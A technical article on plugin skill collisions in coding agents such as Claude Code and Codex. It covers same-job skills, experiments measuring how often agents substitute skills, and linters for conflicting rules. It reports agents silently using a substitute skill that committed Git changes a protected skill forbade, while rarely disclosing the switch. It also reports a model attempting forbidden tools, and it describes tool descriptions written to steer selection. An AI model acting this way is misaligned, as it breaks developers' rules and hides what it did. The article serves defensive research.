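The standard's working group has turned down the proposals on identity and precedence. According to Sahu, the group responded to a similar suggestion by saying that the gap was "an intentional omission" and that dictating collision logic "would be too much of an imposition" on people who build hosts.

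The working group has a good case for leaving precedence to hosts. Claude Code and Gemini CLI rank personal and project skills in opposite orders, so any common order would change how existing installations behave on at least one of them. Sahu replies that this makes the same two plugins behave differently on different hosts, which is the problem the standard was meant to solve. The collision rate, intended as a measure of the harm to users, shows that authors reuse names a great deal but not how many people have run the wrong skill as a result.

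The objection is much weaker against qualified names. Open Plugin, the April 2026 draft from which the standard developed, recommended them in the form `plugin-name:component-name`. The draft used a colon because colons stand out, rarely occur in file names and were already in use in Claude Code. For tools, it recommended underscores, since models may handle colons unpredictably. Hosts could decline all of this advice, so it imposed very little, yet version 1.0.0 of the standard has no section on qualified names.

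Two publishers can each release a plugin named `style-guard`, so a checker should also record each plugin's repository, even if the host never shows it.

One compromise would require hosts to report collisions but let each host decide which component takes precedence. Open Plugin came close to this for tool servers with the same name in one plugin. It advised hosts to warn the user and to resolve the collision the same way every time. Extending that rule to skills from different plugins would let every host keep its order of precedence, and a developer would at least know that a skill had disappeared.

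Version 1.1.0 was a working draft in September 2026. Sahu lists an open proposal for namespaces inside a single plugin, which would not help with `style-guard` and `bug-hunter`. Sahu also lists discussions about a dependency field and a format for marketplace indexes. None of these specifies which plugin takes precedence when two plugins use the same name for a component. A checker therefore needs its own table of precedence rules, and its maintainers have to test those rules whenever a host changes.

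### What namespacing leaves to the model

Namespacing lets a script, hook or developer get the intended skill by using `/style-guard:code-reviewer`, even though `bug-hunter` is installed too. Sahu advises authors to put a prefix in the skill's own name, which also helps on hosts that don't add one.

When a developer writes "review my changes" without giving a full name, the model has to choose between `style-guard:code-reviewer` and `bug-hunter:code-reviewer` based on their names and descriptions. If it picks the second, it may edit files even though the developer installed the first to prevent that. The prefix may also be of little help, because many plugins have names that don't describe their function.

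Instructions inside a plugin can also be ambiguous. If another skill in `style-guard` includes an instruction to finish with `code-reviewer`, either reviewer could run because the full name is missing. A checker can search the text of both plugins for such short references and recommend replacing them with full names.

Keeping both skills also makes the list longer. Sahu cites a study in which a model's accuracy in choosing tools fell from 93.1% to 87.1% as the number of available tools grew. For a developer who needs only one code reviewer, uninstalling the other is better than giving both unique names.

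## Finding skills that do the same job

Renaming one of two skills with the same name keeps both available, but the model can still use the wrong one. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests of Claude Code, a project had a skill called `checkpoint`, which saves a handoff note and forbids any change to the state of the Git repository. With only this skill installed, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model saved the note without committing anything. When the researchers added a similar skill named `checkpoint-2` and repeated the request, the model used `checkpoint-2`, committed the work and didn't report which skill it had used.

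Comparing names would not have caught this because the names differ, and neither would checking whether the agent had finished the task, since it finished both times. The model chooses mainly by comparing the request with the skills' descriptions, and two skills for the same job tend to have similar descriptions. In one public project, `anthropics-skills--docx` and `openai-skills--doc` both handle Word documents, and neither name indicates which one the team prefers.

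Suppose that a developer relies on one skill, the original, and then adds another for the same job. The developer can lose what the original provided in two ways:

- **Substitution**: the host or the model uses the added skill instead of the original, as in the `checkpoint` case.
- **Interference**: the model uses the original, but the added skill still changes the result, for example because the model also follows some of its instructions.

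The model may also use neither skill and do the job in its own way.

### Retrieving candidates and judging them

To find such pairs, a checker can combine a quick search with a slower reading of the most likely matches:

1. **Embed the names and descriptions.** The checker computes an embedding of each skill's name and description, much as ConfuGuard does for package names.
2. **Retrieve the nearest candidates.** For each new skill, the checker calculates the cosine similarity to every installed skill, a score that approaches 1 as two embeddings become more alike. It keeps the ten highest.
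3. **Judge each candidate.** A language model reads both SKILL.md files in full and decides whether the two skills do the same job.
4. **Store the verdict.** The checker saves it with the hashes of both files and repeats the judgement only if one of them changes.

If a plugin adds 8 skills to a machine that already has 96, there are 8 × 96 = 768 pairs. Comparing their embeddings is almost instant, but having a language model read every pair takes longer. If the check keeps only the ten nearest candidates for each new skill, the model makes 8 × 10 = 80 judgements, and this number stays the same on a larger installation. Some projects in Yan and colleagues' data had copied in whole collections of up to 1,382 skills, which would make 11,056 pairs with the same plugin.

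Judging each pair of skills in both orders is worthwhile because language models can be sensitive to which skill comes first in the prompt. This gives a more reliable verdict but takes 160 judgements instead of 80. It is also worth comparing the plugin's own 8 skills with one another, since they can overlap too, and this adds only 28 pairs.

Yan and colleagues asked their judge two questions. Could a request meant for one skill go to the other, judging by names and descriptions alone? And do the two skills do the same job, judging by their full text? A checker needs both answers because they call for different responses:

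| | The descriptions could match the same request | The descriptions are clearly different |
|---|---|---|
| **Same job** | Ask the developer which skill to use | Low risk, until someone edits a description |
| **Different jobs** | Ask for a more specific description | Nothing to do |

Agents can choose the wrong skill when descriptions are similar, even if the skills do different jobs. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested this with pairs such as a skill that adds numbers and one that averages them. Without similar skills in the list, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly every time from up to 20 skills. Adding one similar skill for each original reduced accuracy by 7–30%, and adding two reduced it by 17–63%. The skills were artificial and both models are old, so current agents may do better, but writing more specific descriptions is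 a remedy that takes little effort.

The judge's prompt should also instruct it to decide whether two skills do the same job before it looks at their constraints. *AgentStream* (2026) includes a prompt for deciding whether to merge a new skill with an existing one, based on their jobs, outputs, hard constraints and required tools. That suits merging, but a judge following it could call `checkpoint` and `checkpoint-2` different because only one of them forbids commits. Pairs like this, with the same job but different constraints, are the most important for an install-time check to find.

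Some existing tools implement parts of this procedure. Tessl, which provides tools for managing skills, describes a check in which separate sub-agents compare pairs of skills and label each pair duplicate, overlapping or independent. By default it judges at most 10 pairs, so a plugin with 8 skills would get little more than one judgement per skill. NVIDIA's *Tier 2* describes a tool that uses embeddings to find overlapping skills in a collection. The tool also has a language model verify matches, but only between passages within a single skill. The Python package *skill-guard* compares a new skill with existing ones before a team merges it. Its default method, TF-IDF, measures shared words and gives rare ones more weight, so it could easily miss that "Drafts release notes" and "Writes a changelog" describe the same job. Users should therefore turn on its optional embeddings or language model.

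### Why a similarity threshold is not enough

Reporting every pair above a certain similarity is a poor substitute for using the judge, though it would be simpler. Yan and colleagues grouped pairs of skills from different projects into bands by similarity, and in every band below 0.9 the judge confirmed only 10% to 37% of pairs as doing the same job. A checker that reported all of these pairs would mostly raise false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would avoid those alarms but miss every same-job pair below it, including some with low similarity.

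The right threshold also depends on where the skills come from. To keep at least 95% of the confirmed pairs, the researchers could set the minimum similarity at 0.72 for skills from different projects, but had to lower it to 0.52 for skills in the same project. A threshold tuned on marketplace skills could therefore miss overlaps among a team's own skills.

Two skills can have similar embeddings without doing the same job, because embeddings measure whether texts are about similar things. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SkillRouter* of a skill that transcribes audio on the user's own computer, one that sends it to a cloud service for transcription, and one that synchronises subtitles with a video. All three are about speech and recordings, but only the first two transcribe. Even those two aren't interchangeable if the developer chose local transcription to keep recordings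 private.

Much of the information that distinguishes such skills is in their bodies. Zheng and colleagues tested how well search systems could find the right skill for a task among about 80,000. When the systems could read only names and descriptions, the share of tasks for which they ranked a correct skill first was 37 to 44 percentage points lower. This is a good reason to let the judge read each skill in full, but a weaker reason not to search by description, because a coding agent also chooses skills by description. The search may miss two skills that do the same job but have very different descriptions, but the agent is also less likely to consider both for the same request.

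*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) also found that a language model and an embedding method produced substantially different maps of which skills are equivalent. The language model was given only the skills' names and descriptions, so the difference did not come from reading their bodies.

### How common same-job skills are

The earlier figure that 81% of plugins share a capability name with another plugin comes from comparing plugins across a whole collection. Yan and colleagues instead looked at skills that load together. They began with public SKILL.md files collected on 18 July 2026 from 20,947 repositories. For each repository, they fetched the complete file list and applied Claude Code's loading rules to work out which skills a session there would have. They left out example and test folders, as well as repositories that only offer skills for others to copy. This produced 5,106 installations,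 4,342 of them with at least two different skills.

The researchers paired each skill with similar ones in the same installation, and separately with similar ones by other authors that a developer could plausibly add. They treated near-identical copies as one skill, so that a skill would not count as its own competitor. The search produced 822,109 candidate pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged a random sample of 3,754 and confirmed 1,639 as same-job pairs. From this sample they estimate that:

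- 23.5% of installed skills already have a same-job skill in the same installation.
- 63.7% have one by another author that a developer could add.
- In projects that had copied a whole collection of skills, 37% of the skills the judge examined had a same-job skill alongside them, compared with 19% in other projects.

The estimates are probably low, because the judge compared each skill with only its most similar candidate, and public repositories rarely include a developer's personal skills or plugins. At a rate of 23.5%, about 23 of the 96 skills in the example above would already overlap with another that does the same job. An install-time check should therefore report only pairs that involve a new skill. Otherwise, the developer's first installation would produce a long list of overlaps that already existed.

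The verdicts depend on how GPT-6 Astra interprets "the same job". It gave almost the same verdicts when it judged 200 pairs a second time. On another 100 pairs, its agreement with two human raters was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which supports only tentative conclusions by the study's own standard. The raters' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.76, so part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as the same job.

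### What the added skill changed

To measure the effect, Yan and colleagues ran 312 of the confirmed pairs in Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. Of these pairs, 84 came from the same installation, and the researchers constructed the other 228 from different projects. Each pair had one request and one small starting repository, and the request never named a skill or described its conventions. The agent worked with the original skill alone, the added skill alone, both together, and the original with an unrelated skill. Including later tests, the study totaled 6,368 runs, 169,294 tool calls and 542 hours of agent time.

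Either skill can usually finish the task, so the researchers needed a measure other than task completion. Before any run, they had GPT-6 Astra list each skill's core functions. A core function is a requirement that a competent model would usually not meet without the skill, that appears word for word in the skill's text, and that someone can check in the output. One example is `checkpoint`'s ban on Git changes. The model ranked each skill's core functions, putting rules with words such as MUST or NEVER first. To score a run, the researchers took the first three core functions that applied to the request. The run's fidelity is the share of these it fulfilled, so two of three gives 67%.

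A core function is exclusive if the other skill in the pair doesn't include instructions for the same behaviour. Of the core functions that applied, 73% were exclusive. These are the functions a developer could lose.

Adding the same-job skill had these average effects:

| Measure | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used the original skill | −19.9 | −23.1 to −16.7 |
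| Tasks completed | +1.9 | −1.0 to +4.9 |
| Fidelity to the original skill | −2.6 | −4.4 to −0.8 |
| Exclusive core functions fulfilled | −5.6 | −7.3 to −3.8 |
| Shared core functions fulfilled | +0.1 | −2.8 to +2.9 |

A test that only counted completed tasks would have shown no harm. The losses were in the exclusive functions, as one would expect if the added skill had taken over some of the work.

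The record of tool calls shows which skills the model used:

| Skills used | Original installed alone | With a same-job skill | With an unrelated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, with or without the other | 70% | 50% | 64% |
| Only the other | – | 12% | 0.1% |
| Neither | 30% | 38% | 36% |

Adding any skill made the model somewhat more likely to use no skill, but only a skill that did the same job regularly replaced the original. Most of the loss in fidelity came from runs that didn't use the original, with just 20% from runs that did, where interference could occur.

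An average loss of 2.6 points is small, but even replacing the original skill in every run would have lowered this measure by only 11 points. Runs fulfilled 57.3% of the original's three main core functions when it was installed alone, and 46.3% when only the added skill was installed. Installing both caused about a quarter of that loss. The average also gives a heading format the same weight as a ban on commits, and a team that installed a skill for its ban may care a great deal about the one run in eight that used only the other skill.

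Use of the original fell by 18.3 points in the pairs that projects had installed together, so the constructed pairs don't seem to have exaggerated the effect much. GPT-6 Astra also drafted the requests and scored many of the results, which could have introduced errors. But the loss was larger when scripts did the scoring (4.2 points) than when the model did (1.2 points), so the model's judgement is unlikely to have caused the loss.

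The experiment covered only skills that could run offline, about half of those in the confirmed pairs. It also used the raised limit on Claude Code's skill list, so results may differ under the default limit.

They then repeated the main comparison in Codex, with three OpenAI models and 193 of the pairs. Use of the original fell by 18.2 points, compared with 20.1 for the same pairs in Claude Code. Fidelity on the first three exclusive functions fell by 3.4 points, compared with 4.6 in Claude Code. Task completion again did not drop. The problem is therefore not specific to Claude Code, although they ran the full set of tests only there.

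### The effects of location, order and description

For 81 pairs whose skills had the same name, Yan and colleagues also moved the added skill to different places. The original stayed in the project:

| Location of the added skill | Change in runs that used the original |
|---|---|
| The same project, with `-2` after its name | −16.9 points |
| The developer's personal folder | −35.0 points |
| A plugin | −6.2 points |

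The personal skill had the largest effect because it overrides the project skill. The model used the personal skill in 46.5% of these runs and read the hidden project skill's files in 29.2%, so an override doesn't fully remove the original.

When the added skill was in a plugin, the model used it in only 2.9% of runs. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to keep a project skill, but if someone installs a plugin to improve on that skill, the plugin's version may hardly ever run. The experiment didn't compare two plugins, so it doesn't show whether a model would choose `style-guard:code-reviewer` or `bug-hunter:code-reviewer`.

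Reversing the order of the skills in the list changed the use of the original by only 0.6 points, which is well within chance. A checker therefore can't fix a conflict by moving the preferred skill to the top.

Studies of tool selection suggest that the description matters more, though they tested older models. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models groups of five interchangeable tools and found that all seven had strong preferences. The best predictor of a tool's use was how closely its description matched the request, although the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, added a sentence to a tool's description saying that it was the most effective one and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used it over seven times as often as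 an identical tool without the sentence. When the descriptions were identical too, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first tool in the list. Blankenstein and colleagues found that position mattered most when no tool stood out, which may be why it mattered so little for skills with different descriptions. A checker should flag sentences that praise a skill or demand its use without saying what it does, since they could draw requests away from similar skills.

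Agents seldom tell developers that they have substituted one skill for another. Yan and colleagues found 113 runs in which the agent used the added skill instead of the original, though both were in the project. The agent named the added skill in its final reply in only one of those runs (0.9%). It never mentioned that another suitable skill was available or asked the developer to choose.

### When the model loads both skills

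Interference caused little of the loss in those tests, but it may be severe when a model has both skills in its context. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) put both skill files in the prompt and told the model to follow every rule, so it didn't have to choose between them. They wrote 16 pairs of same-job skills, each skill with six rules that a program could check and one worked example. Seven models followed 93–99% of a skill's rules when it was alone but only 61–62% when the other skill was also present, a drop that did not occur with an unrelated skill.

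Each test included one pair of contradictory rules, so the model could not follow every rule. But in 45–78% of outputs, it followed all of one skill's remaining rules and none of the other's, even though those rules were compatible. For example, a model asked for a commit message wrote it entirely in one skill's format and left out the lines that only the other skill required.

The worked examples caused most of these one-sided results. Each example showed an output that followed only one skill, and the models copied its format. When both files ended with an example that followed both skills, one-sided results fell to 1–15%. Telling the model which skill had priority did not bring back the missing rules. Telling it to apply both skills helped the two strongest models, but even then only about one output in five was fully correct.

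The most reliable remedy was to replace both skill files with a single merged one. With merged skills written by Claude Opus 5.5, all seven models followed 96–99% of the compatible rules. But a skill merged from two third-party plugins needs its own review, and somebody has to maintain it because it won't receive updates from either plugin's author. Merging makes most sense for two skills that a team uses every day and whose rules it wants to keep.

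These results probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the skills to interact and most of the models were small. They also re-examined Yan and colleagues' published runs. The share of requirements found only in the original skill that Claude Code met was about 8 points lower in runs that used both skills than in runs with the original alone. The runs that used both weren't a random selection, so other differences may explain part of that gap.

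### A guard at the first read

A host can prevent most substitutions by intervening when the model first opens a skill. Yan and colleagues define the first read as the first tool call that invokes a skill or opens or runs a file in its folder. In 97% of the runs where the agent opened the added skill first, it had not yet changed any file, so blocking the read would have left no file changes to undo.

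The researchers found 79 combinations of a skill pair and a model in which one run opened the original skill first and another opened the added skill first. Opening the added skill first lowered the share of the original's exclusive functions that a run fulfilled, by an average of 9.4 percentage points. The drop was 22.1 points for Haiku 4.5, but there was none for Opus 5, which often read both skills.

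The researchers then built a guard, a hook that runs before each tool call. If the model tries to open the added skill before reading the original, the hook blocks the call and returns a message directing the model to the original. Once the model is using the original, the hook continues to block the added skill. The hook never gives the model the original's requirements, so any improvement has to come from the model reading the original itself.

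They tested the guard on 187 combinations in which the model had previously opened the added skill first, running each with and without the hook. The hook denied a first attempt to open the added skill 179 times, and the model then switched to the original in 96% of these cases. Fulfilment of exclusive core functions was 9.1 points higher with the hook over all runs. The gain was 17.8 points where the model tried the added skill first both with and without the hook. The redirected runs did as well as runs without the hook that had opened the original first, and task completion did not fall.

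These were the cases most likely to benefit, so the average gain across all same-job pairs would be smaller. The result is still strong evidence that the first read causes the loss, because the researchers changed only whether the hook was active. Even Opus 5 improved by 12.8 points in the runs where it had tried the added skill first.

### Declaring a winner before any request

The guard needs a way to identify which skill to protect. In the experiment, this was always the original skill, and every request was for the task it performs. On a developer's machine, two skills for writing changelogs are two folders with neither marked as the original, and the hook can't determine which one the developer prefers from a similarity score or the judge's verdict.

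The install-time check is a good moment to ask. If the developer already uses `draft-notes` and a new plugin called `team-docs` brings a skill called `changelog-writer`, the checker could save the answer like this:

```
{
  "job": "write a changelog",
  "use": "release-helper:draft-notes",
  "instead_of": "team-docs:changelog-writer",
  "files": ["<SHA-256 of the first SKILL.md>",
            "<SHA-256 of the second SKILL.md>"]
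}
```

The hook would read this record during each session, and the checker would prompt the developer again if either file changed. A team could keep the record in its repository so that the same choice applies to everyone. If the developer doesn't answer, keeping the older skill is the safer default, because the developer may already depend on it.

A plugin's author shouldn't decide alone which skills the plugin replaces. The code change *Extension override skills* adds a `replaces` field, where an extension lists the skills it supersedes. In its example, one extension replaces five skills and reduces a project's list from 13 to 8. This works well inside one organisation, but when plugins come from strangers, the checker should treat the field as a proposal and show it to the developer. Otherwise, any author could switch off a competitor's skill.

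A fixed winner can also be wrong for a particular request. A developer may want both code reviewers at different times, and a guard as strict as the one in the experiment would always block one of them. The hook should let a skill through when the developer types its name. In the forum thread *How do you handle overlapping Codex skills in larger skill catalogs?*, a Codex user prefers to choose for each task, with a separate step beforehand that groups the competing skills and picks the smallest useful set. This suits different requests better, but it returns the choice to a model, which could again pick the skill without the ban on commits.

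The model's choice can also change between runs of the same request, or with the wording of the request, which isn't known at install time. Even among pairs the judge had confirmed, only about one run in eight used the added skill and not the other. A confirmed overlap therefore justifies asking the developer which skill they prefer, but is a poor reason on its own to refuse the plugin.

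## Checking one plugin's rules against another's

Two plugins can have different names, do different jobs and still contain rules that an agent can't follow together. Here are the relevant lines from two invented plugins, with their line numbers:

```
container-kit, publish-image/SKILL.md
   3  description: Builds and publishes a container image.
   4    Use when a service is ready to ship.
  12  Use `docker push` to publish the image.
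```

release-policy, prepare-release/SKILL.md
   3  description: Prepares a service for release.
   4    Use when the user asks for a release.
   9  Never run `docker push`. The build server publishes images.
```

`docker push` uploads a container image, which is a program packaged with everything it needs to run, to a registry where other machines can download it. One skill publishes images and the other prepares releases, so a check for skills that do the same job could easily pass both. But a developer who asks the agent to release the payments service may trigger both skills, and the agent will then have to break one of the rules.

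### The fields of a contract

To compare the two skills, a checker first rewrites each as a contract with the same fields. The full skills might produce these:

| Field | Meaning | `publish-image` | `prepare-release` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the skill applies | A service is ready to ship | The user asks for a release |
| Preconditions | What must already be true | The image builds | None |
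| Required actions | What the agent must do | Run `docker push` | Create a release branch |
| Permitted tools | What the agent may use | `docker` | `git` |
| Forbidden tools | What the agent must not use | None | `docker push` |
| Effects | What changes as a result | A new image in the registry | A new branch |
| Stopping condition | When the agent finishes or hands over | The registry confirms the upload | The branch is ready for the build server |

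A direct conflict between contracts A and B then has a simple definition:

```
For some situation s and some action a:
  A's trigger and preconditions hold in s
  B's trigger and preconditions hold in s
  A requires a in s
  B forbids a in s
(or the same with A and B exchanged)
```

The two skills conflict because `publish-image` requires `docker push`. If it only allowed the command, the agent could obey both by not pushing. A linter that treats "may" as "must" will report many compatible rules as conflicts.

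The two skills can also conflict when they start at different times. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Agent Skills* that in Claude Code, a skill's pre-approval of commands lasts only for the turn that invoked it, while its instructions can remain in the model's context. A ban that the model read an hour ago may still be there when another skill calls for the banned command. The linter should check whether both rules could be in force during one session.

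### Four kinds of rule conflict

| Kind | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | One skill requires `docker push` and another forbids it | Choose which rule applies |
| Tool mismatch | One skill needs the shell and another plugin takes it away | Restore the tool or do without the skill |
| Competing claims | Two skills each rewrite `CHANGELOG.md` in their own format | Give the file to one skill |
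| Order-dependent rules | Two skills each add a line at the end of a commit message | Write one rule that fixes the order |

A tool mismatch may not appear in the skills' prose. Xia and colleagues describe a Claude Code header field, `disallowed-tools`, that removes tools only for the turn in which the skill runs. If `prepare-release` enforced its ban with a hook instead, the hook would stay active for the rest of the session and would also stop `publish-image` from pushing a test image after the release was over.

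Competing claims are easy to overlook because neither skill forbids anything. The linter has to compare what the skills do, such as which files and settings each one changes.

Order-dependent rules are harder to check, even for people. Razmara and colleagues included 16 pairs of rules in their benchmark that an output can satisfy together only if the writer arranges it carefully. In one pair, a commit message has to end with a block containing the ticket number, and its last line has to be a signature. A message can satisfy both if the signature comes after the ticket number. A co-author who hadn't seen the labels found all 16 outright contradictions in the benchmark but recognised only 8 of the 16 order-dependent pairs, calling four of the others contradictions and missing four completely.

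### How a linter compares rules

aiscope is an open-source linter for the instruction files of Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. It works entirely with fixed patterns and makes no calls to a language model. It goes through five steps:

1. Extract the rules. aiscope splits each file into bullets and paragraphs and records where each one starts. It evens out capitals, punctuation and word endings, then looks for a topic, a value, a condition and whether the text prefers or forbids the value. "Don't use camelCase" becomes a ban on one value of the topic "naming".
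2. Resolve the scope. The linter reads file patterns from each file's header and works out others from its location, so a file in `apps/web/` applies only to that folder.
3. Compare the rules in pairs, topic by topic.
4. Grade each conflict as high or low severity.
5. Report the file and line of both rules.

The second step can rule out an apparent conflict. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two spreadsheet skills. One recommends the Python library `openpyxl` for editing formulas, and the other allows only Python's standard library for auditing workbooks. The rules contradict each other only if the linter loses the information about which phase of the work each covers.

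aiscope's *Conflict kinds* defines four kinds of finding:

| Kind | When it fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clash | Two files prefer different values on one topic | camelCase and snake_case |
| PolarityConflict | One file prefers a value that another forbids | "use 4 spaces" and "do not use 4 spaces" |
| Duplicate | Two files contain the same rule, or two skills or sub-agents have the same name | Two sub-agents called `reviewer` |
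| AgentToolMismatch | An instruction calls for a tool that a sub-agent's list excludes, or a sub-agent mentions tools but has no list | "use the bash tool", when `reviewer` has no bash |

aiscope gives a clash or polarity conflict high severity if the rules are in different files, their scopes overlap, and the combined confidence is at least 0.85, and low severity otherwise. Only high-severity findings make `aiscope check` fail. aiscope's *Scope and applyTo* explains that rules for `**/*.py` and `**/*.ts` don't overlap, because no file is both Python and TypeScript, but rules for `apps/web/**` and `**/*.ts` do.

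The confidence condition currently seems to have no effect. According to the README, each pattern match has a confidence between 0.85 and 0.97, and aiscope's source code uses the lower of the two values for a pair. Every pair therefore reaches 0.85, and the severity depends only on the files and scopes. The source code also gives high severity to duplicate rules with overlapping scopes. Two plugins that both contain the line "Run the tests first" would fail the check, though an agent can follow both.

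The aiscope README lists a project's `.claude/skills/` folder among the places it reads, but not the folder where Claude Code stores plugins. An install-time check could copy the skills of the new and the installed plugins into a temporary project and scan that. The scan would have to run in the default mode, because the quieter `--specific` mode never compares the rules of skills and would miss every contradiction between them.

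### The `docker push` conflict by hand

A person applying the definition to the two invented skills would ask four questions:

- Can both skills apply? Yes. "Release the payments service" matches the trigger of `prepare-release`, and the service may be ready to ship once that skill has finished.
- Do the rules concern the same action in the same place? Yes. Both name `docker push`, and neither limits its rule to one registry or environment.
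- Are both rules binding? Yes. Line 12 is the only way of publishing that `publish-image` offers, and line 9 has the word "never".
- What happens if the agent picks the wrong one? Other machines could download an image that nobody has approved, so the severity is high.

The linter's message could then be:

```
HIGH  Contradictory rules about `docker push`
  Requires: container-kit, publish-image/SKILL.md, line 12
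  Forbids:  release-policy, prepare-release/SKILL.md, line 9
  Both can apply when the user asks to release a service.
```

Once the developer has chosen a rule, the host should enforce it, because a model may not follow a choice that is only written into the prompt. In one of Razmara and colleagues' tests, the prompt stated which skill's rule took priority when two conflicted, but the two strongest models tested followed that rule in only 59% and 73% of outputs. If the developer chooses the ban here, a permission setting that denies `docker push` is much more reliable than a prompt instruction.

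### What keyword rules get wrong

aiscope would not find this conflict. It has ten topics, all of them about coding style or tooling, such as indentation, imports and package managers, and none covers commands like `docker push`. It also skips code blocks, which is where many skills put their commands.

The linter mdpact comes closer. mdpact's *conflict/cross-tool-policy* describes a rule that looks for a tool name in backticks. It gives a warning if the name appears near a word such as "use", "run" or "prefer" in one file and near "never", "don't" or "forbidden" in another. mdpact's *conflict/tool-policy* applies the same test within a single file. Judging by those descriptions, the cross-file rule would treat four pairs of instructions as follows:

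| First file | Second file | Real conflict? | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use `docker push` to publish the image | Never run `docker push` | Yes | Yes |
| Use `docker push` when testing locally | Never run `docker` in production | No | Yes |
| Upload the finished image to the registry | Never run `docker push` | Probably | No |
| Use `docker push` to publish the image | Only the build server publishes images | Yes | No |

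The second pair is mdpact's own example of a problem, but an agent can follow both rules by pushing test images from the developer's machine and leaving production alone. Putting both rules in one place, as mdpact recommends, would still make the policy clearer. In each of the last two pairs, one rule doesn't name the tool, so the linter has nothing to match.

mdpact has a stricter rule for more certain cases. mdpact's *conflict/cross-binding* reports an error only if both instructions are binding and have the same verb and object, such as "You must always commit before pushing" and "Never commit before pushing". This should produce fewer false alarms, but it could miss the first pair in the table, where one file has "use" and the other "run".

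aiscope makes both kinds of mistake on its own topics. The source code of version 0.1.1 groups all naming rules together, so it would apparently report a clash between "camelCase for variables" and "PascalCase for classes". It also compares two rules only if their conditions have identical wording. "Use camelCase" and "use snake_case in legacy code" would therefore pass, although an agent editing legacy code can't obey both.

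A keyword rule is still worth running first because it takes almost no time and always points to exact lines. However, a lack of warnings is only weak evidence that the plugins don't conflict, and a person or a language model should read both passages before anyone acts on a warning.

### Contracts written by authors and contracts extracted by models

Linting would be easier if plugin authors filled in the contract themselves. *Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to do this inside an ordinary SKILL.md file. It borrows its fields from GovernSpec, a format for stating the rules of an AI task in a structured file, and suggests 14 sections, including "When To Use", "Inputs", "Workflow", "Permissions", "Human Gates" and "Constraints". These cover most of what a linter needs, but none is specifically for side effects, such as which files a skill rewrites, so competing claims would still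 be hard to find.

Liu rewrote eight public skills in this form and compared them with the originals on synthetic tasks. Six models did the tasks and two judged the results. The rate of critical errors fell from 8.3% to 1.3%. A separate test compared the rewritten skills with longer ones that had similar information but no contract fields. Average scores barely differed, and two of the eight models did slightly worse with the contract. The fields seem to help mainly by making a skill easier to check.

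An agent can still break a contract written into a skill's text. Liu offered eight models simulated high-risk tools. When given the contractual skills, six of the models never tried to use the tools, but Claude Opus 4.7 tried four times, compared with twice when it had no skill. The simulated tools blocked every attempt.

Xia and colleagues describe a different use of contracts, based on a review of 36 agent systems and 51 papers. In their "verifiable skill contract", a skill's author adds criteria, such as an expected change to a file, and a separate program checks them against evidence from a run. The program reports "passed", "failed", "inconclusive" or "verifier error". This shows whether an agent followed one skill, which comparing texts can't. A linter could also compare two skills' criteria before either skill runs. For example, if one skill requires `CHANGELOG.md` to end with a date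 and the other requires it to end with a signature, at least one of the criteria will fail.

Few plugins from strangers will have such contracts, so a model usually has to extract them. SkillGuard, described in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), does this to find skills that have become outdated. It is a different program from the Python package skill-guard, which looks for overlapping skills. SkillGuard extracts each assumption about the outside world, such as a package version or a web address, together with the passage that contains it. A model then marks the assumption as operational if the skill depends on it, or incidental if the text only mentions it. SkillGuard checks only the operational assumptions.

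Checks that didn't make this distinction had a false-positive rate of 40%, whereas SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. With the best model, it found 76% of known changes that broke a skill.

Those figures come from comparing a skill with its environment, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would find conflicts between two skills. But distinguishing operational from incidental text would also help when comparing two skills. A sentence like "Older versions of this skill used `docker push`" contains an allow word and a tool name but isn't an instruction.

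An install-time check would probably work best by extracting a contract from every plugin's text and comparing it with the author's own contract, if there is one. The author's contract may be out of date, just as a declared list of capabilities may be, so any disagreement between the two is worth showing to the developer.

### How many conflicts a linter finds

No published study appears to measure what share of the conflicts between whole plugins a linter catches. The nearest figures come from SkillFusion, a program that must find the conflicts between skills before merging them into one. A model breaks each skill into short rules and gives each rule a type (format, behaviour, tool, priority or style) and a scope. Another model classifies pairs of rules as compatible, a repetition, a hard conflict or a soft conflict, such as "concise code" against "extensive comments".

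Huang and colleagues tested three ways of choosing which pairs to classify, using 300 pairs that people had labelled. Of these, 60 were incompatible:

| Pairs that the model classifies | Conflicts found, of 60 | False alarms, of 240 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type and overlapping scope | 36 (60%) | 5 | 1.0 |
| The same, plus uncertain, global or similar-sounding pairs | 50 (83%) | 9 | 1.8 |
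| All pairs | 55 (92%) | 24 | 7.6 |

The strict filter missed 24 conflicts, and in 22 of those the cause was a wrong type, a wrong scope or a conflict between rules of different types. The filter had discarded most of these pairs before they reached the classifier. A linter should therefore pass a pair to the classifier when the scope is uncertain. The strict filter could also discard our `docker push` rules if the model labelled one as a tool rule and the other as behaviour.

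These results are encouraging, but they would look worse on a developer's machine. One pair in five was incompatible in this test, presumably a much larger share than among real plugins. If only one pair in 100 conflicted and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one alert in five would be correct. The test also started from pairs of rules, so it presumably doesn't count conflicts missed because the program never extracted one of the rules.

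The choice of model also matters. Razmara and colleagues had eight models label 48 pairs of rules that repeated, contradicted or otherwise affected each other. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 48 correctly and reported no false interactions. The other seven each labelled between 2 and 39 correctly and reported between 8 and 61 false interactions. The benchmark's rules are short and artificial, so even the best model may do worse on real plugins.

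### How often a written inconsistency changes the result

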